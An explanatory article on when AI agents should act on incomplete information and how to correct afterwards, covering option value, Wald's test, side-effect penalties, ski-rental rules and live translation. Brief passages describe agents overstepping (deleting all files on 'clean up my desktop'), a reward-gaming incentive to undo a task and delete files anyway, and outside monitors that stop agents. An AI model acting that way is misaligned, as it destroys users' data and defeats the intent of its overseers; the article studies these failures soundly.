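# How AI agents should act before all the information is in, and correct themselves afterwards

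## What it means to commit before the information is complete

AI systems often have to speak or act before they have all the relevant information. A live translator starts translating a sentence before the speaker has finished it. An office assistant sends an email, and a minute later the user changes the task. Both systems have made a commitment, which means that they produced an output others can rely on, or changed something in the world, before all the relevant information arrived. Late evidence is information that bears on a commitment but arrives after it. Researchers disagree about how long a system should wait before committing, and what it should do when late evidence shows that it acted wrongly.

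### One token at a time

Part of the problem comes from the way language models produce text. A language model is a program that predicts the next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026), an experimental comparison of ways to generate text, gives the standard formula, in which the probability of a whole text is a product with one factor for each token:

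p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the text, and computes the probabilities for the next token from the updated text. It never changes a token it has already added, so if the fourth word is a mistake, the model computes every later word from text that includes the mistake. The model can later write "no, that was wrong", but this adds to the text without removing the mistake.

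*From Static Inference to Dynamic Interaction* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models that handle streams of data, sorts systems by how much of the input they have seen when they write. It describes token-by-token writing as the dominant method. Suppose the input has M pieces, and let φ(t) be the number of pieces the model can see when it writes its t-th token. An ordinary chatbot reads the whole prompt first, so φ(t) equals M throughout. The same holds for a system that takes in a long video frame by frame and answers at the end. A live translator writes while the input is still coming, so its φ(t) usually starts below M and never decreases. The read/write policy is the rule for when to take in more input and when to produce output. The best-known policy, wait-k, keeps the output k pieces behind the input.

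A chatbot that has read its whole prompt often still lacks information because the user has not said everything, even though this definition counts its input as complete. A task is underspecified when its correct answer depends on information that nobody has given yet. The missing input would have to come in the user's next message, and there is no guarantee that the user will send one.

Some models can edit as they write. Diffusion language models fill in many positions of a block of text at once and improve the draft over several rounds. *Beyond Replacement* (2026) adds a training method that lets them insert and delete tokens as well as replace them. *Reviser* (2026) describes experimental models that write by moving a cursor and can delete what they have typed. These models deleted text in 93 to 97 per cent of their outputs, mostly to tidy up improbable words, which the paper calls a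 local clean-up and does not treat as evidence of better text. Such edits help only if the model makes them before somebody reads the draft.

In January 2025, the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek showed many people that limit. Fortune (2025) reported that when users asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, the app began to type out an answer, then deleted it and put a refusal in its place. The app was censoring the answer, not correcting a mistake, but deleting an error from the screen can't make readers forget it either.

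### The agent loop

Developers use "agent" to mean a language model that works in a loop of reasoning, calling tools and reading the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. The program builds a prompt from the instructions, the list of available tools and the user's request. The model then generates either a final message or a tool request, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user and requests no more tools, which may be after hundreds of calls.

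Two details in Bolin's account matter for what follows. Because some tools change files, the agent's output includes whatever it has done to the user's machine, and often that is the main output. The prompt also normally grows only at the end. When a setting changes in mid-conversation, Codex adds a new message and leaves the old one alone, since an unchanged beginning lets the server reuse earlier computation. An outdated instruction therefore stays in the model's view, with the newer one somewhere below it. (When the conversation gets too long, the program swaps it for a shorter version.)

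Late evidence can reach an agent between any two steps of the loop. GitHub's developer documentation gives the example of a user who asks an agent to rebuild a login system around sessions and then, partway through, asks for JWT tokens instead. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Mid-turn steering*, the GPT-6 models can take in such a message while they are working. The message waits in a queue, and the model sees it after the server finishes the current piece of output and any tool work already running on OpenAI's side. OpenAI also warns developers that the new message does not change earlier output or undo earlier actions. The agent therefore still has to deal with what it did under the old task.

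### A statement, a belief and a change to the world

What an agent must do to correct a commitment depends on whether the commitment has reached a reader, the model's own context (the text the model works from), or the outside world.

Live translation systems may commit to a statement before they have the whole sentence. German often puts the verb at the end of the clause, so a system translating into English must either wait for the verb or guess it. In one example from *Learning to Translate in Real-time with Neural Machine Translation* (2016), the live version almost matched a translation made from the full sentence, but got the verb "gedeckt" ("covered") wrong. Translating into Russian is difficult because adjectives have to agree with a noun that comes after them. *Can neural machine translation do simultaneous translation?* (2016) shows a system that chose plural adjectives before it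 had seen the singular noun "photography", then translated the noun as "photos" to match. The paper called this premature commitment, a term now used more broadly for settling on one interpretation so early that it prevents useful revision.

A system that translates speech into captions can revise them as more audio arrives. *Low-Latency Neural Speech Translation* (2018) gives the example of translating "I encourage all of you" into Spanish. Before the last word arrives, a typical system outputs "yo animo a todo el mundo" ("I encourage everyone"). After "you" arrives, it changes the ending to "todos ustedes", replacing nearly half the sentence while the viewer is reading it. A system that speaks its translation cannot revise what it has already said. Hoang and Axelrod (2026), in *Learning When to Commit from Partial Speech for End-to-End Simultaneous Speech Translation*, therefore build a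 system that never changes its earlier output. Every two seconds it receives more audio and either waits or appends text. It appends text only if the probability of the most likely next token exceeds the probability that the output should stop there by at least a set threshold. A higher threshold makes the system wait longer before it commits. *Incremental Natural Language Processing* (2018) had already made the general point that answering sooner requires accepting either later revisions or lower quality.

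Beliefs and plans are easier to change than actions, because they are still in the agent's context and nobody outside has acted on them yet. They are also easier to miss. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) split 1,035 medical case files into pieces and showed them to 11 models one piece at a time. The models were given the question at the start and told to wait until they had enough information to answer, but more than 55 per cent of the answers came within the first two turns. On one set of 600 cases, the first diagnosis from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 76.5 per cent of the time. Its diagnosis at the end of the file was right 94.8 per cent of the time, about the same as when it saw the whole file at once. A diagnosis based on half a file may therefore do little harm if the other half arrives and the model uses it. But the small Qwen2.5-3B was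 right less often at the end of the file than at its first answer.

The greater danger is that an early belief stops an agent from looking for more evidence. Doctors call this premature closure, and Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, apply the term to models that answer when it would be safer to ask, abstain or refer the case to someone else. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a model that diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia without requesting any blood tests. A blood count would have pointed to acute leukaemia. Models could often have used the evidence they did not request. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), researchers took cases in which a model had submitted a wrong diagnosis too early and gave it the rest of the necessary evidence. Depending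 on the model, it then ranked the correct diagnosis first in 49 to 78 per cent of those cases. But the researchers left the model's earlier diagnosis out of the context, so the result does not show whether a model would abandon an answer it could see it had already given.

A model can settle on an action before its written reasoning states the choice, so anyone relying on the text to see when the decision is made would notice it late. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) measured which action a model favoured at successive points in its reasoning. The favoured action changed six times on average before it settled. In nearly all of the 753 decisions where the reasoning stated a choice outright, the preference had settled before that statement, typically about 500 tokens earlier.

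Once an agent has sent an email, the message is outside its context, and changing its mind is no longer enough. Gmail gives the sender five seconds by default to cancel a message, and 30 at most, as Levine (2023) explains in *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*. After that, there is no other way to recall it, according to the University of Michigan's help page *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. The agent can only send a second email, and by then the recipient may have acted on the first.

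Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) base a theory of agents on this difference in *Revisable by Design*. They argue that an agent can always restore its context by cutting it back to an earlier point, but can restore the world only in part, to an extent that depends on what it has done. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. An action is reversible if a further action exactly undoes it, as deleting a newly created file does. It is compensable if the agent can't undo it exactly but can make the result acceptable with some loss, for example by cancelling a booking and paying the fee, or by sending a correction after an email. Other actions, such as deleting the only copy of some data, are irreversible. An action's class can depend on the circumstances. Sending an email is reversible while the cancel button works and compensable afterwards, but it may be irreversible if the email gave away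 a secret.

### Revision, retraction, flag and rollback

People use "correction" for several things that an agent can do separately. Revision means replacing an earlier output, belief or plan because of late evidence or a discovered error. The Spanish caption's ending was revised this way, without any statement that the earlier version was wrong. Retraction means saying that an earlier statement was wrong. An agent can do this without having a replacement, for example by writing "the total I gave you was wrong and I don't have the right one yet".

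A flag is a notice that an earlier output is doubtful or wrong, sent to the people who may have relied on it. If a user has forwarded the wrong total to a colleague, for example, a retraction in the chat window does not reach that colleague.

Rollback means returning the agent's context, and as far as possible the world, to an earlier point in the run. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a menu that lets users restore the conversation, the files or both. Restoring only the files keeps the discussion of what went wrong in the model's context, whereas restoring both removes it. Anthropic's documentation lists changes that the menu does not undo, including those the agent made to files through shell commands and, normally, those the user made by hand. A rollback also doesn't notify anyone who copied the faulty code before the user restored the files, and their copies remain faulty.

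### An agent that is 60 per cent sure

An example with invented numbers shows why the timing matters. An agent can read a request in two ways, and its current reading is right with probability 0.6. If it acts on that reading, it gains 100 if the reading is right and loses 100 if it is wrong. It could instead wait for the user's next message, which would reveal which reading the user meant, but it would lose 10 from the delay.

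The expected value of acting now is the average of the two outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−100) = 60 − 40 = 20

If doing nothing is worth 0, acting is better, and with these stakes that holds whenever the reading is more likely right than wrong. The 20 is an average, since each request either gains the agent 100 or loses it 100. Over ten such requests, it would on average gain six times and lose four times. The calculation assumes that the 0.6 is accurate and that a wrong action is never corrected. Whether 20 is a good result depends on what the agent could get by waiting, or by acting in a way it can undo.

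### Three views of what the agent should do

One view is that an agent should delay actions it cannot undo until it knows more, and meanwhile take only steps that keep its choices open. Another is that an agent cannot know what is coming or when, so it should commit early under a fixed rule whose worst case is known in advance. A third is that an agent should act at once on its best reading of the available evidence, treat the result as provisional, and revise it when later evidence arrives.

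Much of the disagreement is over questions of fact. Holding back works well only if a model can tell when it has seen enough evidence; otherwise it will wait too long or, like the model that diagnosed septic shock, not wait at all. A fixed rule relies less on the model's judgement, but whoever sets it has to know roughly how much harm delay and error cause. Acting provisionally requires the most from the agent afterwards. It has to be able to undo the action or repair the effects, it has to change its mind when new evidence contradicts its first conclusion, and the people who relied on the first version have to be told that it was wrong.

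## The case for holding back what cannot be undone

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out an old project folder. The agent can move the files to a recycle bin or permanently delete the only copies. If the user asks for a file back a minute later, only an agent that used the bin can restore it. Those who want agents to hold back argue that the agent should weigh this difference when it chooses, before anyone knows whether the user will want a file back. Economists worked out in 1974 how much weight the difference should get.

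### The price of giving up a choice

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the decision whether to develop wild land. A developer can build on it later, but nobody can turn built-up land back into wilderness. People don't yet know how much later generations will value the wilderness, but they will learn more over time. The French economist Claude Henry independently analysed the same kind of decision that year. Both analyses imply that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should demand a higher return from an irreversible act than from a reversible one.

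A small example with invented numbers shows why. Built-up land will be worth 50 in the future. Wild land will be worth either 100 or 0, with equal chances, so it is also worth 50 on average. Building now also brings some immediate profit. A planner who waits until the value of wild land is known can keep the land wild if it is worth 100 and build on it if it is worth 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75 on average, so building now makes sense only if the immediate profit is more than 25. A planner who compared only the two averages would miss this and build for any profit at all. If people could remove the buildings and restore the wilderness for free, any immediate profit would justify building now, because the planner could correct the choice later.

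Economists call this 25 the quasi-option value. If D is the future value of developed land, W the future value of wild land, and E[ ] means the average over what might happen, then:

quasi-option value = E[max(D, W)] − max(E[D], E[W])

The first term is the average result of choosing after learning, and the second is the best average result of choosing without learning. The difference is never negative, and it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since the planner in the example cares only about averages.

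The OECD's account of cost-benefit analysis gives three conditions for this value to exist: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. An agent can easily face the first two without the third. If the user has gone home and nobody else knows what they meant, the agent gains nothing by waiting. Asking a question can create an opportunity to learn, because it may bring information that would not otherwise have come.

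### What waiting is worth to an agent

The agent in the earlier example was 60 per cent sure of its reading, stood to gain or lose 100, and could expect 20 on average from acting at once. Suppose it waits for the user's next message instead, acts if the message confirms its reading, and otherwise does nothing. The delay costs 10, so waiting is worth:

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 − 10 = 50

Waiting beats acting by 30, because the agent still gets the full gain when its reading is right and avoids the loss of 100 that it would otherwise suffer four times in ten. Waiting is better as long as the loss from delay is less than 0.4 × 100 = 40. If the agent could also carry out the other reading once it knew that one was right, and gain 100 from it, waiting would be worth 90.

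In general, if the agent's interpretation is right with probability p and acting on a wrong one causes a loss of L, waiting is better than acting when the loss from delay is less than (1 − p) × L. The table applies this to four cases.

| Case | Chance of being wrong | Loss if wrong | Waiting is better if the delay costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 0.4 | 100 | 40 |
| A more confident agent | 0.05 | 100 | 5 |
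| The same confidence, with more at stake | 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 |
| An action that costs 5 to undo | 0.4 | 5 | 2 |

With a delay cost of 10, the agent should wait in the first and third cases and act in the other two. An agent may therefore have good reason to wait when it is 95 per cent sure and to act when it is only 60 per cent sure. The last case assumes that the agent will notice its mistake and undo it before anyone suffers.

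The calculation also assumes that the user's message will come. Suppose it comes only with probability q, and the agent acts on its original reading if it doesn't. Waiting is then worth 10 + 40q, while acting now is still worth 20. The agent should therefore act now if q is below 0.25, even though a wrong action would be just as harmful as before.

Economists have used "option value" for two different quantities, and the example has both. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how the environmental concept, quasi-option value, relates to the one Dixit and Pindyck developed for business investment. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, worked out the exact relation. Quasi-option value is what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait. For the agent this is 40, the difference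 between waiting for the message (50) and waiting just as long but then acting without it (10). The Dixit–Pindyck value is the net advantage of waiting when learning is possible, which here is 30. An agent that treated the 40 as its net gain would leave out the 10 it loses by delaying.

These examples offer a choice between acting fully and not acting at all. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that some of the conclusions change when a decision-maker can develop part of the land. Agents can often act in part too. An agent that has to email 500 customers can send the message to ten of them first and read the replies. Those ten emails can't be unsent either, but sending them may be the least risky way to learn whether to send the other 490.

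### How much evidence is enough

In the example, a single message is enough to decide. More often, an agent collects unreliable clues one by one and has to decide when to stop. The standard method for this is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War and published in 1945. It let inspectors of military supplies stop testing as soon as the results were clear enough.

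Suppose an agent has to work out whether a user wants some files deleted or archived. It can check clues such as the folder's name, earlier messages and the company's rules on keeping records. Suppose each clue points to deletion with probability 0.75 if the user wants deletion, and 0.25 if the user wants archiving.

1. The designer chooses the error rates to tolerate. Let α be the chance of deleting the files when the user wants them archived, and β the chance of archiving them when the user wants them deleted.
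2. These rates set two thresholds. The upper one is ln((1 − β)/α) and the lower one is ln(β/(1 − α)), where ln is the natural logarithm. If both error rates are 5 per cent, the thresholds are 2.94 and −2.94.
3. For each clue, the agent divides the probability of seeing it if the user wants deletion by the probability of seeing it if the user wants archiving. It takes the logarithm of the result and adds it to a running total. Here a clue for deletion adds ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10, and a clue for archiving subtracts 1.10.
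4. If the total reaches the upper threshold, the agent deletes the files. If it reaches the lower one, the agent archives them. Otherwise it looks for another clue.

A run might look like this:

| Clue | Points to | Running total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | deletion | 1.10 | continue |
| 2 | deletion | 2.20 | continue |
| 3 | archiving | 1.10 | continue |
| 4 | deletion | 2.20 | continue |
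| 5 | deletion | 3.30 | stop and delete |

With these numbers, the agent stops when one side is three clues ahead, which takes 5.6 clues on average. An agent that looked at a fixed number of clues and followed the majority would need nine to keep both error rates under 5 per cent. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, for independent observations and two fixed hypotheses, no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

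The designer can set the two error rates to different values, which makes the test useful for irreversible actions. Suppose the designer tolerates wrongful deletion only once in a thousand cases and leaves the other rate at 5 per cent. The upper threshold rises to 6.86, so the agent deletes the files only when the clues for deletion are seven ahead. The lower threshold hardly moves, and the agent still archives the files when the clues for archiving are three ahead. The extra caution delays the agent mainly when the user does want the files deleted, in which case it now needs about 13 clues on average.

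Wald's test can be combined with the earlier calculation. If the agent starts out 60 per cent sure that the user wants deletion and then finds three more clues for deletion than for archiving, it should be about 97.6 per cent sure. With a loss of 100 for a wrong deletion, waiting longer can reduce the expected loss by at most 2.4. If the delay itself causes a loss of 10, the agent should act.

The probabilities are hard to get. An inspector of shells can estimate how often a bad batch produces a dud, but an agent rarely knows how often the owner of a folder called "old" wants its contents destroyed. The simple addition also requires the clues to be independent. If a message merely repeats the folder's name, an agent that counts both has counted one clue twice. The user may also want something other than deletion or archiving. A language model's own confidence estimates might stand in for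 the missing probabilities, but only if they are accurate.

### A penalty for losing access to states

Developers could train an agent to avoid closing off its options, rather than rely on it to work out their value each time. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. If the reward covers only the task, the system isn't penalized for breaking things along the way. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2019), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues added a penalty for making parts of the world unreachable.

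The system's reward becomes the reward for the task minus λ × d, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and d measures the loss of access:

d(s; b) = (1/N) × Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the state the agent is in, b is a baseline state, and N is the number of possible states. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to a state x. It is 1 if the agent is already there, gets smaller as the route gets longer, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. The sum runs over all states x and counts only losses, so the agent can't make up for destroying one thing by making another easier to reach.

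Suppose a computer has two folders, A and B, and no backups. There are four possible states, depending on which folders exist. For simplicity, let R be 1 for any state the agent can reach and 0 for any it can't. While both folders exist, the agent can reach all four states. If it deletes A for good, it can no longer reach two of them, so d = 2/4 = 0.5. If it deletes both, it can no longer reach three, so d = 0.75. If it has made a backup first, d stays at 0. A simpler penalty that depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state would be 1 after the first deletion and still 1 after the second, so an agent that had already deleted one folder would have no reason to spare the other.

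The choice of baseline matters because the most obvious one, the state of the world when the agent started, penalises the agent for changes that other people make. In one of the paper's simulated worlds, a person is about to eat sushi from a conveyor belt. An agent with this baseline has a reason to interfere, because eating the sushi can't be undone.

Another possible baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. In a second simulated world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Under this baseline, the agent has a reason to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if it had done nothing. An office agent with the same incentive might cancel a scheduled deletion, as the user asked, and then delete the files itself.

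The paper's solution is to compare the results of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if it had done nothing at that step. Once the vase is safe, the comparison is with a world where it stays safe, so putting it back on the belt brings a penalty. The method also projects both courses forward, assuming the agent does nothing further, to catch delayed effects such as a vase that breaks several steps later.

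These experiments used small grid worlds in which a program could list every state. Nobody can list the states of a company's computer network, and almost everything an agent does there makes some state unreachable, if only by adding a log entry. The formula gives a lost log entry and a lost customer database the same weight if each cuts off the same number of states. It also leaves out the OECD's third condition, so the penalty for deleting folder A is the same whether the user's next message will arrive in a minute or never.

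### What developers ask of their models

Developers of language models now give most of this advice in ordinary words. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to think and behave. Anthropic recognises that stopping to wait for a person can take a lot of time when Claude is working alone on a long task. It asks Claude to look for ways to avoid the delay, such as finding a way to put a question to someone, or making its choices clear and reversible, while it keeps working. It also asks Claude to take special care with potentially destructive actions. Mistakes can spread further when an agent works alone, and Anthropic reasons that the moment just before such an action is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

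Anthropic's constitution also advises Claude to raise concerns about a task before starting it rather than give up halfway, just as a surgeon with doubts should decline an operation rather than stop in the middle of it. A half-finished job can do more harm than one that is finished or never started.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which the company reorganised on 29 October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models are taking more consequential actions, so they need good judgement where their instructions don't address a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Harm minimisation includes accounting for an action's foreseeable consequences, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).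 A new subsection explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want, which can save an agent from interrupting someone with a question that earlier messages already answer.

In the edition of a year earlier, OpenAI (2025) distinguished between misunderstanding a task and carrying it out badly. In its example of a misunderstanding, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To prevent this, OpenAI told its models to work out which actions are sensitive to their assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. To limit the damage from bad execution, it told them, among other things, to control side effects, express uncertainty and stay within bounds. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, combines both aims by saying that an agent with underspecified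 instructions should fill in the details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world.

OpenAI's test of sensitivity to assumptions is different from a test of reversibility, and an agent needs both. If deleting a file is right under every plausible reading of the request, asking which reading the user meant wastes time, even if the deletion is permanent. If the right action does depend on the reading but the agent can easily undo it, asking may still take more time than it saves. An agent has the strongest reason to ask when the action depends on a guess and can't be undone.

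In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions of the spec and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The main criticism was that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. For pausing, a difficult case would be one where both the delay and the mistake are seriously harmful.

A developer can also leave part of the decision to a monitor outside the agent. Partnership on AI's report *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automated monitors that watch an agent as it works and can stop it or call in a person. How strong the monitoring should be depends on the stakes, whether the action is reversible, and what the agent can do. The report counts financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending communications as irreversible. This is stricter than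 the classification by Zhai, Li and Wang, who usually count a sent email as compensable.

### Delay has victims too

The main objection to holding back is that waiting also does harm. Flights sell out, deadlines pass, and patients get worse while waiting for a doctor to approve treatment. In Arrow and Fisher's example, leaving the land alone keeps every choice open, but for an agent, doing nothing is sometimes the irreversible choice. Suppose an agent watching a bank account sees transfers that look like theft. If it waits for the owner to wake up, the money may be gone for good. The OECD notes that costs and benefits can both be irreversible, and Anthropic writes in Claude's constitution that failing to help is usually costly, even when it is worth it.

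The other part of the objection is that users may start to approve without reading if an agent asks for approval at every step. Partnership on AI warns that badly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm users and operators. In the running example, an approval from someone who hasn't read the request gives the agent no information. The delay reduces the value by 10 and the agent then acts on its original reading, so waiting is worth only 10, compared with 20 for acting at once. Asking is worthwhile only if the user checks properly more than a quarter of the time. A system with too many approval requests can therefore be slower than one with none and hardly any safer.

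Defenders of holding back reply that only the irreversible step has to wait. An agent can search, compare, draft and calculate without asking anyone, then stop before it sends, pays or deletes. If a job has 200 steps and the user needs 30 seconds to read and approve each request, asking at every step would take 100 minutes. If only three steps are irreversible, asking about those takes a minute and a half, and the user is more likely to read three requests than 200. The agent can often reduce the number further by replacing an irreversible step with a reversible one, such as moving files to a bin instead of deleting them or reserving a room with free cancellation. By the same reasoning, the agent watching the bank account should freeze it, because a temporary freeze is easy to lift and the stolen money may be impossible to recover.

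This reply answers much of the objection, but it requires an agent that can recognise the irreversible step on reaching it. It also works badly when the steps are useful only if all of them are completed. An agent moving a company's records to a new system may be able to undo each step, yet stopping midway would leave the staff with two incomplete sets of records. Such an agent should ask before the first step, as Anthropic's advice about raising concerns implies, although that is when it knows least about what it will find.

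Some work has no reversible part to do while waiting for more information. An interpreter at a live event cannot take back words the audience has heard, and the longer the interpreter waits to speak, the further the listeners fall behind.

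## The case for committing early under a rule with a known worst case

An interpreter can avoid falling further and further behind a speaker by deciding in advance how far behind to stay. The interpreter will sometimes guess a word wrongly, but knows how late the audience will hear it. Those who favour committing early want agents to follow similar rules. The calculations in the previous section needed probabilities, such as the chance that the agent has misread the request or that the user will write again. An agent often has no good estimate of these, but it can still follow a rule that limits its losses whatever happens.

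In computer science, an online algorithm is a rule for making decisions before all the input has arrived. Computer scientists often judge such a rule by its competitive ratio, which is its worst-case cost divided by the cost of the best choice in hindsight. A rule with a ratio of 2 never costs more than twice as much as the choice a perfectly informed agent would have made.

### Waiting for an unknown time

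The standard example is ski rental. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for B, but doesn't know how many days they will ski. An agent may face the same problem when a user asks for a report without saying whether it is for engineers or customers. The agent can wait for an answer or write both versions. Each minute of waiting is like a day's rent, and the extra work of writing both versions is like buying the skis for B = 10.

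The break-even rule tells the skier to rent for B − 1 days and buy on day B. There are two cases:

1. If the skiing ends before day B, the skier has only rented, which was also the cheapest choice in hindsight.
2. If it lasts until day B or longer, the skier pays B − 1 in rent and B for the skis, or 2B − 1 in total. Buying on the first day would have cost B. The ratio is (2B − 1)/B = 2 − 1/B.

The agent with the report should therefore wait nine minutes and write both versions at the start of the tenth. At worst it loses 19 when it could have lost 10, a ratio of 1.9.

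No other fixed day gives a better guarantee. Suppose the skier buys on day d and the skiing ends that day, for a total cost of d − 1 + B. If d is less than B, renting throughout would have cost d, so the ratio is 1 + (B − 1)/d, which is more than 2 − 1/B. If d is more than B, buying at once would have cost B, and the skier has paid more rent than under the break-even rule, so the ratio is again more than 2 − 1/B.

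A skier who picks the day to buy at random can do better on average. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024) gives the best possible ratio for such a rule as e/(e − 1), about 1.58, and credits the result to Anna Karlin and colleagues. The probability of buying on a given day rises towards day B. In the report example, the probability that the agent stops waiting would be about 6 per cent at the start of the first minute and about 15 per cent at the start of the tenth. Its expected cost would be at most 1.54 times the lowest cost possible in hindsight, though in an unlucky run the cost could still reach 19.

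Other decisions are about which offer to take. In the secretary problem, an employer interviews n candidates in random order, must accept or reject each one on the spot, and wants the best. An agent faces the same problem when it buys a spare part from sellers whose offers expire immediately. The best rule is to reject roughly the first 37 per cent (1/e) of the offers, then take the first one that is better than all the earlier ones.

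To see why, suppose the agent rejects the first r offers. If the best offer is number i, the agent gets it only if the best of the i − 1 offers before it was among the r rejected ones, which has probability r/(i − 1). Averaging over all positions gives:

P(success) = (r/n) × [1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1)]

With ten offers, rejecting the first three gives a 40 per cent chance of getting the best, compared with 10 per cent for picking at random. As the number of offers grows, the best share to reject and the chance of success both approach 1/e, or about 37 per cent.

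This guarantee is weaker than the one for ski rental because it depends on the offers arriving in random order. If prices rise steadily, the agent rejects the three cheapest offers, never sees a better one, and has to take the last and most expensive.

### Learning which rule to follow

An agent that makes many similar decisions can learn from them which rule works best. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss it would have had by always using the rule that turned out best. Suppose an agent has ten rules for how long to wait before acting on an unclear request, and it handles 1,000 requests. After each request, it can work out the loss each rule would have produced, on a scale from 0 to 1.

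The multiplicative-weights algorithm treats the rules as N "experts":

1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. Before each decision, pick an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follow it.
3. After the decision, multiply each expert's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is that expert's loss and η sets how fast the agent learns. Return to step 2.

Over T decisions, the expected regret is at most:

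(ln N)/η + ηT/8

The first term is the loss from having to find a good expert, and it shrinks if the agent learns faster. The second is the loss from overreacting to recent losses, and it grows if the agent learns faster. The proof uses the sum of the weights, which falls quickly when the agent's losses are high but can't fall below the weight of the best expert. The agent's losses therefore can't be much higher than that expert's.

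Setting η to √(8 ln N / T) gives the smallest bound, √((T/2) ln N). With N = 10 and T = 1,000, η is about 0.136, so an expert that does as badly as possible on one decision loses about 13 per cent of its weight. The regret is at most √(500 × 2.303), or about 34. If the best rule would have lost 200 in total, the agent's expected loss is at most 234. Over 100,000 decisions the bound is 339, which is a tenth as much per decision.

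The bound holds for any sequence of losses, including one that an opponent designed to mislead the agent. It guarantees only that the agent will do nearly as well as the best of the ten rules, so the agent can still do badly if all ten are bad.

Feedback often arrives late. A user may not complain about a wrong email until the agent has sent nine more. The agent can handle this delay by running ten copies of the algorithm in rotation, so that each copy gets its feedback before its next turn. Each copy makes 100 decisions and has a regret of at most 10.7, so the total regret is at most 107 instead of 34. In general, if feedback takes D turns to arrive, the bound grows by a factor of √D. The method also assumes that the feedback eventually arrives and shows how the rules the agent didn't follow would have done. An agent that learns only how its own choice turned out has a weaker guarantee.

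### Using a prediction that may be wrong

A worst-case rule can be wasteful when the agent has a good idea of what will happen. If the user nearly always answers within a minute, preparing for a long silence makes little sense. But relying on a prediction alone is risky. A skier who keeps renting because of a forecast of a short season may go on paying rent indefinitely if the forecast is wrong.

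Kumar and colleagues combine the two approaches. The skier chooses a number λ between 0 and 1, where a lower λ means more trust in the prediction. If the prediction is at least B days of skiing, the skier buys early, on day λB. If the prediction is fewer than B days, the skier buys late, on day B/λ. Both numbers are rounded up. The ratio is at most 1 + λ if the prediction is exactly right, and at most 1 + 1/λ however wrong it is.

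| λ | Maximum ratio if the prediction is right | Maximum ratio if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |

With λ = 0.5, the agent in the report example writes both versions at the start of the fifth minute if it predicts a long silence. If the prediction is right, its total is 14, compared with a best possible total of 10. If the user answers during that fifth minute, its total is still 14, but the best possible is 5. Choosing the moment at random improves both ratios. For large B, λ = 0.5 then gives about 1.27 times the best possible total when the prediction is right and 2.54 times when it is wrong.

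A language model might supply a range of possible waiting times with a probability for each. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) covers this case and proves that if an algorithm keeps its extra cost over the best plan to the order of √B when the probabilities are right, its extra cost when they are badly wrong must be at least of the order of B log B. Richer predictions therefore don't remove the trade-off. Someone still has to decide how far to trust the model, which takes evidence about how often it is right.

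### Translating before the verb arrives

The wait-k policy is a fixed rule for live translation. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *STACL*, give a formula for the number of source words the system has read when it chooses its t-th output word:

g(t) = min(k + t − 1, |x|)

Here |x| is the length of the source sentence, so the system stays k words behind until the sentence ends and then finishes the translation. Consider the German sentence "Sie hat das rote Auto gestern verkauft" ("She sold the red car yesterday"), with k = 2:

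| t | English word | g(t) | Last German word read | Has the system read the matching word? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She | 2 | hat | Yes |
| 2 | sold | 3 | das | No, "verkauft" is word 7 |
| 3 | the | 4 | rote | Yes |
| 4 | red | 5 | Auto | Yes |
| 5 | car | 6 | gestern | Yes |
| 6 | yesterday | 7 | verkauft | Yes |

The system has to choose the English verb after reading only "Sie hat das" ("She has the"). To read the German verb first, it would need k = 6, which means reading all but one word of the sentence before writing anything.

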